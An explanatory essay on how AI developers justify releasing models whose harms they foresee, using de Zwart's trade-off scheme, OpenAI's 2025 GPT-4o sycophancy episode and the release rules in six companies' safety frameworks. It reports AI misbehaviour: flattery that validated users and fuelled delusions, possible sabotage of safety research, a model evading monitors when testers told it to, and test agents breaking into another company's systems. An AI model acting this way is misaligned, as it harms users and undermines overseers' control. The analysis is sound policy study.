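# How AI developers justify releasing models when they foresee harms they do not intend

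## What is a harm that a developer foresees but does not intend?

A foreseen but unintended harm is one that someone expects, or at least considers possible, as a result of their actions, but neither aims at nor uses as a means to their aim. Medicine and war produce such harms, and so does the release of general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers test these models, often publish what they think may go wrong, and then release them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Presumably nobody at those companies wanted this to happen, but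 they had considered the possibility before they released the models.

### Intending, foreseeing and being able to foresee

Suppose a doctor prescribes a strong anti-inflammatory drug to relieve a patient's arthritis pain, knowing that it causes stomach bleeding in, say, one patient in a hundred. She foresees the bleeding but does not intend it, because her plan would fail if the pain never eased but not if the bleeding never happened. Suppose the patient also takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding far more likely, and the doctor never asks about it. She does not foresee this extra danger, but it is foreseeable because any competent doctor would have asked.

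Criminal law draws nearly the same distinctions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US states, a person causes harm purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", which corresponds to intended harm. Someone who foresees harm causes it knowingly if they are aware that it is "practically certain", and recklessly if it is only a risk and the person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A person who should have been aware of such a risk, but was not, acts negligently, which corresponds to merely foreseeable harm. Someone who knowingly runs a substantial risk for a good enough reason is not reckless, because the risk must be "unjustifiable".

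A developer cannot justify a harm just by showing that it was unintended. Even the doctrine of double effect, the best-known defence of the idea that side effects are easier to justify than harms used as means, requires a good weighty enough to offset the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. She could not justify the death by saying that she only foresaw it. The same article describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. So when a critic accuses a company of deliberately hurting its users and the company answers that the harm was unintended, the two may still agree on everything the company knew.

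### Where the harm comes from

Some of the harm that developers foresee comes from other people misusing their models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks, sorts risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In cases of misuse, the user has bad intent and instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The paper gives the example of a hacker who gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure. The harm then depends on another person's choice, and developers can point to that choice when they divide up the blame.

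Side effects of ordinary use can cause harm without anyone misusing the product. A user asks about a rash and acts on a confident wrong answer. A student hands every essay to a chatbot and never learns to write, or a translation agency lays off half its staff. Bengio and colleagues would put the wrong answer under malfunctions and the other two under systemic risks, which arise from the way AI changes behaviour and institutions. For a developer deciding on a release, the important similarity is that people use the product for the purposes the company offers it for, and some users or bystanders end up worse off.

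The remaining source of such harm is the model itself, which may take a harmful action that neither the developer nor the user asked for. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment when the AI system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, and they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias the model picked up in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses one version, sabotage, at length. An AI company or a government might let a model write much of its critical code, and the model might then plant security holes or distort the results of safety research. Anthropic says this could result from a dangerous goal that the model pursues persistently, a dangerous goal that surfaces only occasionally, or an innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting.

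These categories can overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), which would be both misuse and misalignment. An error by a model that runs a power grid could count as a side effect of ordinary use or as unwanted behaviour, depending on how much the operators had left the model to decide.

### How sure the developer is

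If a drug causes bleeding in one in a hundred patients, a doctor who gives it to one patient takes a small risk, but a manufacturer that sells it to a million can be almost certain that about 10,000 will bleed. Large AI developers are in the manufacturer's position. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. With that many users, even a rare fault will almost certainly harm someone, though nobody can name the victims in advance.

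Other harms are probable but not certain, such as a serious crime in which the model plays a part. Still others are improbable but catastrophic, and developers tend to rate their likelihood in words rather than numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that they would help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk for novel kinds "low", with substantial uncertainty. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A harm with a low rating can still matter a great deal, because risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

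### An invented model

Suppose a company releases a model called Lark, and 50 million users each have 20 conversations with it a month, for a total of one billion conversations a month.

If a model has a billion conversations a month and one in 100 asks for medical advice, it has 10 million medical conversations. If one in 1,000 of those gets a seriously wrong answer, there are 10,000 such answers, and if one in 100 of the people who receive them acts on the answer and comes to harm, 100 people are injured each month as a side effect of ordinary use. If the cases are independent, the chance of a month with no injuries is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the harm is nearly certain.

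In the misuse case, two hundred criminal groups try to use Lark to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom, and each has a 0.6% chance of succeeding within the year. The chance that all of them fail is 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 30%, so the harm is probable, with about a 70% chance that at least one group succeeds.

Lark also works unattended inside electricity companies. Its developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model, through some behaviour nobody asked for, will disable the grid so badly that a million people die. This improbable catastrophe amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, although in 9,999 years out of 10,000 it would kill nobody.

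The estimate of 100 deaths is less reliable than the estimate that the medical advice injures 1,200 people each year, so weighing one directly against the other is a mistake. The company can count injuries for a few months and correct its estimate. It cannot check the estimate of 1 in 10,000 by waiting. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths are 1,000 a year, and experience will probably not reveal the error until it is too late.

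A developer can also foresee harms from the same source with different degrees of certainty. Some fraudsters will certainly use Lark to write scam emails, and there is a small chance that a terrorist will get real help with a weapon from it. If Lark carries out a million tasks a day and deletes the wrong files in one of every 100,000, it will delete the wrong files about ten times a day.

### Residual, absolute and marginal risk

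The hospital attacks also show that the size of a risk depends on whether it is measured before or after safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied safeguards such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests or vetting users. If each criminal group would have had a 3% chance of success against an unprotected Lark, the safeguards have reduced the chance of at least one successful attack from 99.8% to a residual risk of 70%.

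Absolute risk is the total level of risk, whoever contributes to it. Anthropic describes it as the risk that the whole industry would impose if all developers had models and practices similar to its own. If every developer's model were like Lark, the criminals would gain nothing by switching products, and the absolute risk would again be 70%.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what other available systems and tools already pose. Suppose weaker rival models already gave each group a 0.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one successful attack was then about 63% before Lark appeared, and Lark raised it by 7 percentage points, to about 70%. Both figures are accurate for the same model in the same year, but reporting only the 7 or only the 70 would give readers very different ideas of what the company has done.

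### The choices at release

A developer that foresees a harm can limit access to a model instead of either releasing it fully or withholding it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and most later discussion uses some version of that scale.

In a general release, anyone can sign up and use the model through the company's website or from their own software. The company keeps the weights on computers it controls, so it can watch for abuse, fix faults and withdraw the model. A staged release begins with a small selected group and then widens. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that a gradual start leaves more time to find problems, and that any problems found may have done less damage. A restricted release stays limited to the selected group. Shah and colleagues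 propose it for models with dangerous capabilities, which a developer could limit to vetted users and particular uses.

When developers release a model with open weights, they publish its parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta did this with Llama 4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it with R1. Bengio and colleagues list among the benefits that researchers with little funding can study the model, speakers of minority languages can adapt it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But a malicious user can train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall every copy. The developer therefore also has to foresee what other people's altered versions will do. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

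A developer can also withhold the model. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then its top model. Withholding a model does not eliminate the risk, since the company's own staff may still use it, and Anthropic includes models it runs only internally in its risk assessment. Solaiman describes a tension between reducing risk and concentrating power, and a model that only its maker can use concentrates power the most.

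### Where developers write the harms down

A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it must do before release. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. Only a minority cover harms such as large-scale discrimination or the sexual exploitation of children. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, and the company addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Such a framework would not cover Lark's 100 injured people a month.

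Harms that a developer foresees but does not intend might appear in the system card, the document the developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known faults and safeguards. A system card describes one model at one point in time. It can include a troubling result without any argument that releasing the model was still right.

Anthropic's policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report is supposed to explain whether, and why, the company believes the benefits justify the risks, at least for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy, notes that these reports go beyond system cards by assessing both overall and marginal risk and by giving the company's reasons for continuing. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment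 so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test".

A developer that publishes a description of a harm and then releases the model anyway cannot plead ignorance, the most common excuse for doing harm, so it must justify the release in another way. Keeping quiet would not restore the excuse, because negligence covers what a person should have foreseen, and any developer in the field can foresee a danger that experts and rival companies have described in public. Yet Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model, so outsiders depend heavily on the reasons the developer chooses to give.

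## How does de Zwart separate accidents from harms that were allowed?

Social scientists have also tended to excuse governments by pleading ignorance on their behalf. When a policy does damage, they usually call it an "unintended consequence", which readers take to mean that nobody foresaw it. In 2015 Frank de Zwart, a social scientist at Leiden University, argued that officials often do foresee the damage and go ahead anyway. Researchers who assume the damage was unforeseen will ask why officials failed to predict it, when it would be better to ask why they accepted it.

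### How "unanticipated" became "unintended"

De Zwart starts with the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who published an article in 1936 on why purposeful action so often has "unanticipated consequences". Parvin and Pollock (2020) summarise his answer in *Unintended by Design*, an essay on how technologists talk about side effects. People may lack knowledge, misjudge their situation, or wrongly assume that what worked last time will work again. They may also want an immediate result so badly that they never consider what else will follow. These reasons help to explain why someone failed to foresee a harm, but not why someone who foresaw it went ahead.

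In his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton used "unanticipated" and "unintended" as synonyms. De Zwart thinks this happened because Merton had become interested in explaining customs by their social functions. Merton suggested, for example, that the Hopi rain dance might persist because it strengthens the group's identity, even though it does not bring rain. This kind of explanation emphasized that the dancers did not intend the effect, so "unintended" was the natural word. Such explanations went out of fashion in the late 1970s, but "unintended" remained in common use. De Zwart found 110,000 Google Scholar results for "unintended consequences" and 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences".

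De Zwart also thinks the confusion survives because it is convenient. Analysts look clever when they discover a side effect that officials supposedly missed, and officials avoid a painful discussion about whom they chose to hurt. Parvin and Pollock describe the same habit among people who design technology. In a conversation they put together from several real ones, an enthusiast for "smart cities" listens to a colleague's worries about mass surveillance and hacking. He replies that there are always unintended consequences, as if that settled the matter, even though his colleague has just told him what they are.

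### The category that went missing

De Zwart's remedy is to ask separately whether people intended a result and whether they anticipated it.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | The planned result | Permitted outcomes |
| **Not anticipated** | (empty) | Unforeseen outcomes |

The cell for intended but unanticipated results is empty because nobody can act to bring about a result without having it in mind. Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones*, object that a person can intend a kind of result without anticipating its size. They would fill the cell with benefits that turn out larger than planned. Their objection matters more for harms. If a government expects a new industry to raise pollution by 0.5% and it rises by 75%, the government foresaw only a small part of the increase, and Singh and Kotasthane would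 count the rest as unanticipated.

De Zwart wants researchers to notice permitted outcomes, such as the stomach bleeding that a doctor accepts when she prescribes an anti-inflammatory drug. He expects such outcomes to be common in government, because anticipating the results of policies is a large part of what governments do. People who each act on their own have no such job, and it would be strange to blame them for failing to predict their combined effects.

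China's one-child policy shows the difference, because the government allowed a shortage of women that parents had not foreseen. In 2010 Chinese parents were having 118 boys for every 100 girls, because many families who could have only one child made sure that it was a son. No couple planned a national shortage of women, and few are likely to have thought much about it. But officials had anticipated it, according to research by Greenhalgh that de Zwart cites, although scholars often describe the shortage as an unintended consequence of the policy. Party propagandists knew that rural couples might abandon or kill infant daughters. The government told rural officials to teach that girls were worth as much as boys, but it also forbade scholars to address the sex ratio at birth.

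De Zwart's other main case is the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, studied the presidents' decisions and found that military and civilian specialists had told them in striking detail where those decisions would lead. He concluded that it was a myth that the United States had slid into a quagmire no president had chosen, through small steps that each promised success. Ellsberg supposed that the presidents went on because they saw no alternative, or because the alternatives looked worse in the short run. He thought they and their supporters liked the image of quicksand because it made the presidents seem less to blame.

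### Why people go ahead

Once a researcher has established that someone foresaw a harm, ignorance no longer explains the decision. De Zwart suggests other explanations. The decision-makers may have accepted the harm as a lesser evil than doing nothing, not cared about it, or gambled that things would not turn out too badly. They may also have weighed the harm morally, for instance with the doctrine of double effect. De Zwart does not rank these explanations and says that the answer depends on the case.

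Which explanation is right affects what someone would have to show to defend the decision. If it was a lesser evil, they would have to show that the alternative was worse and that there was no third option. A gamble might be defensible if the odds were good and the people who stood to lose had some say in it. Indifference explains a decision without justifying it. The decision-makers may also have had several reasons at once, or different reasons from one another.

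In a 2019 commentary on studies of the European Union's foreign policy, de Zwart and Karolina Pomorska refined the scheme by dividing unintended consequences into welcome and unwelcome ones.

| Unintended consequences | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | Bonus | Trade-off |
| **Not anticipated** | Windfall | Accident |

Suppose the developer of Lark, the invented model, built it for office work. If the company expected students to learn languages from it too, that benefit is a bonus. If Lark turns out to be good at spotting dangerous combinations of medicines, which nobody had thought of, that is a windfall. The wrong medical answers that the company predicted are a trade-off, and an injury of a kind nobody there had thought of is an accident. De Zwart and Pomorska warn that people have reasons to mislabel all of these. Policymakers like to present windfalls as bonuses,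 as Merton had already noticed, and a supposed accident may be a trade-off that somebody has covered up.

Their main example of a trade-off is the EU's cooperation on migration with Afghanistan, Libya and Turkey, whose poor human rights records put migrants in danger. The EU does not intend this danger but accepts it in return for control over migration.

De Zwart and Pomorska also look for conditions that make trade-offs more likely. One is attachment to core values. Officials absorb their institution's norms and then accept harms that follow from acting on them. During negotiations over a trade agreement with the United States, for example, the European Commission was willing to risk a public backlash because it was committed to free markets and hoped for a very large reward. The other condition is urgency. The feeling that "we have to do something" is common in foreign policy, and it can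 come from lobbyists and experts as well as from a crisis. After the Arab revolts began, the EU hurried to set up farming programmes in the region, which ended up undermining its own goal of empowering small farmers. Values and urgency could plausibly affect an AI company in the same way if its staff believe that their technology will do enormous good and that their rivals are close behind.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

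OpenAI has described one of its release decisions in enough detail to apply the scheme to it. On 24 April 2025 the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. Users quickly complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

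OpenAI published two post-mortems. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it explained that it had been trying to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, and had relied too much on short-term feedback. It added that qualities such as supportiveness can have "unintended side effects". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, gives a much fuller account and treats the harm as more serious. Besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

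The fault came from OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes, each an apparent improvement on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

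Before the release, the company had several kinds of evidence about the new version:

- Its automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day.
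- Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI writes that it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and it now says that releasing it was "the wrong call".

OpenAI and its employees disagree about how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel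 to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy internally but never recorded it as a formal finding.

### Was it an accident or a trade-off?

OpenAI describes a decision to release the model despite a risk it had foreseen. It knew that sycophancy was a risk with this model and that some testers disliked the new version, and it considered holding the version back. By its own account, then, it accepted a vague fault in exchange for an update that users preferred. OpenAI also writes that "we didn't catch this before launch", which would make the flattery an accident, but it failed to anticipate only how bad the fault would be. Singh and Kotasthane's objection allows the release to be a trade-off up to the amount of harm that OpenAI expected and an accident beyond that.

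If the employees are right about the Slack channel, less of the harm was accidental. The testers would already have identified the exact fault that users complained about a few days later, and only its scale would have been a surprise.

Of de Zwart's reasons for going ahead, a gamble best fits OpenAI's decision, because the company had good metrics and a vague worry, and it relied on the metrics. The release is hard to call a lesser evil, since neither post-mortem mentions a deadline or a competitor, or argues that users would have suffered if OpenAI had kept the old version for another month. The post-mortems also don't describe anyone weighing what most users would gain against what the most vulnerable might lose. Attachment to core values may have played a part, if a company's trust in its own metrics counts as a core value. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate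 at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success. OpenAI could limit the risk by withdrawing the update within days, but ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

The rollback looks more like a trade-off than the release does. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, knew this. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes a post he wrote that weekend, complaining that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back any further because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding. If so, the company accepted a fault it knew about to keep benefits it wanted, which is what de Zwart and Pomorska mean by a trade-off.

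OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, amid press reports that some users had developed delusions, but quickly restored it for paying subscribers after many others protested. According to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, Altman told users in October that the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want" and promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. By then, nobody could have called further harm an accident. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when lawsuits over users' suicides and breakdowns were under way.

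The restoration also makes it harder to say what OpenAI intended. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth". To Vima reports that the model's popularity and its potential for harm seem to have come from the same tendency to form emotional bonds with users by mirroring and encouraging them. OpenAI wanted to give people back the quality that its critics blamed for users' delusions, but it did not want anyone to become deluded. De Zwart's table would count the bond as intended and the delusions as unintended, though the same conversation could produce both.

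### What the scheme cannot settle

De Zwart and Pomorska caution that researchers cannot infer intentions from documents and declarations alone. They recommend long interviews, close observation and a reconstruction of how each decision was made. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows why public statements are not enough. The company said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to To Vima, people briefed on the decision told reporters that OpenAI had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. Post-mortems and employees' memories of having had doubts have a further weakness, because they come from people who already know how things turned out.

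Documents such as system cards are better evidence of what a company anticipated than warnings from outsiders. De Zwart and Pomorska consider it safe to say that the danger to migrants was anticipated because journalists and academics had pointed it out so often, but those warnings show only that officials had every opportunity to know. In the case of the trade agreement, researchers found that the Commission could have anticipated the scale of the protests but did not expect them, perhaps out of hope.

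People within an organisation may also differ in what harms they foresee. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology years before the GPT-4o update and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on suicide and eating disorders. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users from chatbots that keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account is good evidence that she foresaw the harm, but it does not establish whether the people who approved the April update did. De Zwart and Pomorska's question, "who anticipated what?", has to be asked separately about them.

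Anticipation comes in degrees too, but the table has only two rows for it. The Lark developer's near-certainty that bad medical advice will injure people, its 1 in 10,000 estimate for a deadly failure of the power grid, and a tester's feeling that a chatbot is slightly off would all count as anticipation. A company that listed every harm it could imagine would have hardly any accidents, however careful it was, while almost all the harms caused by a company that avoided looking for them would count as accidents. It would be perverse to give a developer the milder label because it had tested less. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, which is partly why the flattery can look like an accident. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of computer science researchers, avoids this problem, much as negligence law does, by defining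 unintended consequences to include those that innovators could have foreseen but did not address.

Calling something a trade-off is not in itself a criticism, since doctors make trade-offs with almost every prescription. De Zwart and Pomorska note that supporters of the trade agreement thought its side effects a lesser evil than having no agreement, while opponents thought the reverse. Both sides could have agreed on what the Commission foresaw and still disagreed about whether it should go ahead. The term can even be too generous, because it implies that decision-makers weighed the harm, and de Zwart allows that they may not have cared about it. Parvin and Pollock worry that talk of trade-offs makes a compromise look inevitable when a better design might avoid it. For example, OpenAI did not have to choose between releasing the April update and scrapping it, because it could have waited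 for the sycophancy tests its staff were already working on.

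## What do the companies' own policies require before a release?

OpenAI's safety framework did not require it to wait for those sycophancy tests. The company had published the current version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), nine days before it began rolling out the GPT-4o update. The framework covers only capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, not possible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Flattery that gradually harms a vulnerable user would be unlikely to meet these criteria.

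OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, for example by giving a novice real help with a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented way to cause severe harm, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen that could kill millions. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development.

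At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, which can include accepting any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

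### Six companies' rules

Most large developers follow a similar sequence before a release, in which they test a model's capabilities, apply safeguards and seek internal approval. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary of the policy, reports that an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the model is safe enough, before a model is broadly deployed. The April 2026 update, version 3.1, also added lower "tracked" levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, these prompt an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical.

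Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta rated models as moderate, high or critical risk. It could not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and it had to stop developing a critical-risk model. In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as broader and more rigorous.

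METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists frameworks from xAI and Microsoft in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. xAI's August 2025 framework required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. These limits are easy to check, but a model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would meet the second one. Microsoft's February 2025 framework requires that safeguards reduce the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

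| Framework | What triggers the rule | What the company must show | Who decides, and who can object | What it mainly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | A report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable model | Whether, and why, benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve in one situation | Harms short of catastrophe; no threshold for cyberattacks |
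| OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | High or Critical capability | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Chief executive or designate; board can reverse | Persuasion; harms below the "severe" level |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | A critical capability level, with earlier checks at tracked levels | An adequate safety case | Internal governance body; outside experts may advise | Harms that are not severe |
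| Meta, new framework (8 April 2026) | In the 2025 rules, a high or critical risk rating | In the 2025 rules, risk reduced to moderate | Senior leaders | In 2025, everything but cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons; scope since widened |
| xAI (August 2025) | Planned deployment | Scores within the pass marks | xAI's own staff, including designated "risk owners" | Misuse likely to cause fewer than about 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
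| Microsoft (February 2025) | High or critical risk in a tracked area | Risk reduced to low or medium, and benefits that outweigh the rest | Executives in charge of AI governance; staff can report concerns | Harms outside weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy |

The companies disagree about whether their frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a threshold for models that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, arguing that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive", because OpenAI would still have to do its part even if society needed to help. Five months after OpenAI dropped the category, Google DeepMind (2025) added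 harmful manipulation to its framework. Anthropic had also considered persuasive models, but thought the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

Harms that build up from ordinary use mostly fall outside all six frameworks, even when the total is large. Lark's bad medical advice would injure thousands of people within two years, but OpenAI's framework probably wouldn't cover it, because people could already find bad medical advice in 2021.

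### How OpenAI applied its rule to Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework for the first time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that threshold can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In this situation, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold, but it had not done so.

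OpenAI had already paused some training after agents running one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned run. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It released the model two days later.

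The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, since the company delayed valuable work and spent heavily on safeguards. It is less clear whether OpenAI complied fully. It did not halt all development, but it could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards as it went along, because the framework doesn't set requirements for where or in how much detail to specify them.

The standard for release is even vaguer. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI has other filters and monitors for requests that get past the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. These results may be good enough, but the framework gives no figure to compare them with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness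 Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that because the framework did not state how sure the company must be, it "isn't much of a commitment".

### What Anthropic promised in version 2.2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, began as a similar threshold rule. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic repeated its promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

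The process worked as follows:

1. Anthropic compared a new model with the last one it had tested fully. A new round of full tests was due if the model represented at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale and efficiency of its training, or if six months' worth of other improvements had accumulated.
2. The tests had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any of the policy's capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell short, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.
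3. A model over that threshold needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic had to show, for example, that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to get dangerous help from it consistently.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards met the standard. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust is a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect some of its directors.
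5. If the safeguards fell short, Anthropic had to restrict the model. It could use temporary measures such as blocking some answers, but if these were not enough it had to withdraw the model. If it could not keep the weights secure, it had to delete them.

The most demanding requirement of this rule came in the second step, where a company that could not rule out a danger had to act as if the danger were real. A model's benefits did not affect whether it passed. Anthropic said it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" when it designed the standards, so it did the weighing in advance, for all its models at once. But it never said how much risk was acceptable, and a reader could not work that out from the list of safeguards.

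### What version 3.4 requires instead

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, appears to be the latest. The central document is now the Risk Report, in which Anthropic must describe each catastrophic threat, the evidence about its models, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic then weighs that risk against the benefits in a "risk-benefit determination".

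Anthropic's own experts write the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide what it means for the company's plans. They must "promptly" tell the board and the trust what they decided. Version 2.2 of the policy required them to do this before moving forward. The board and the trust get a vote only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors' models already pose.

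The trust can also ask for an external review. Otherwise, Anthropic must commission one only if a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out information readers need to judge the report. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

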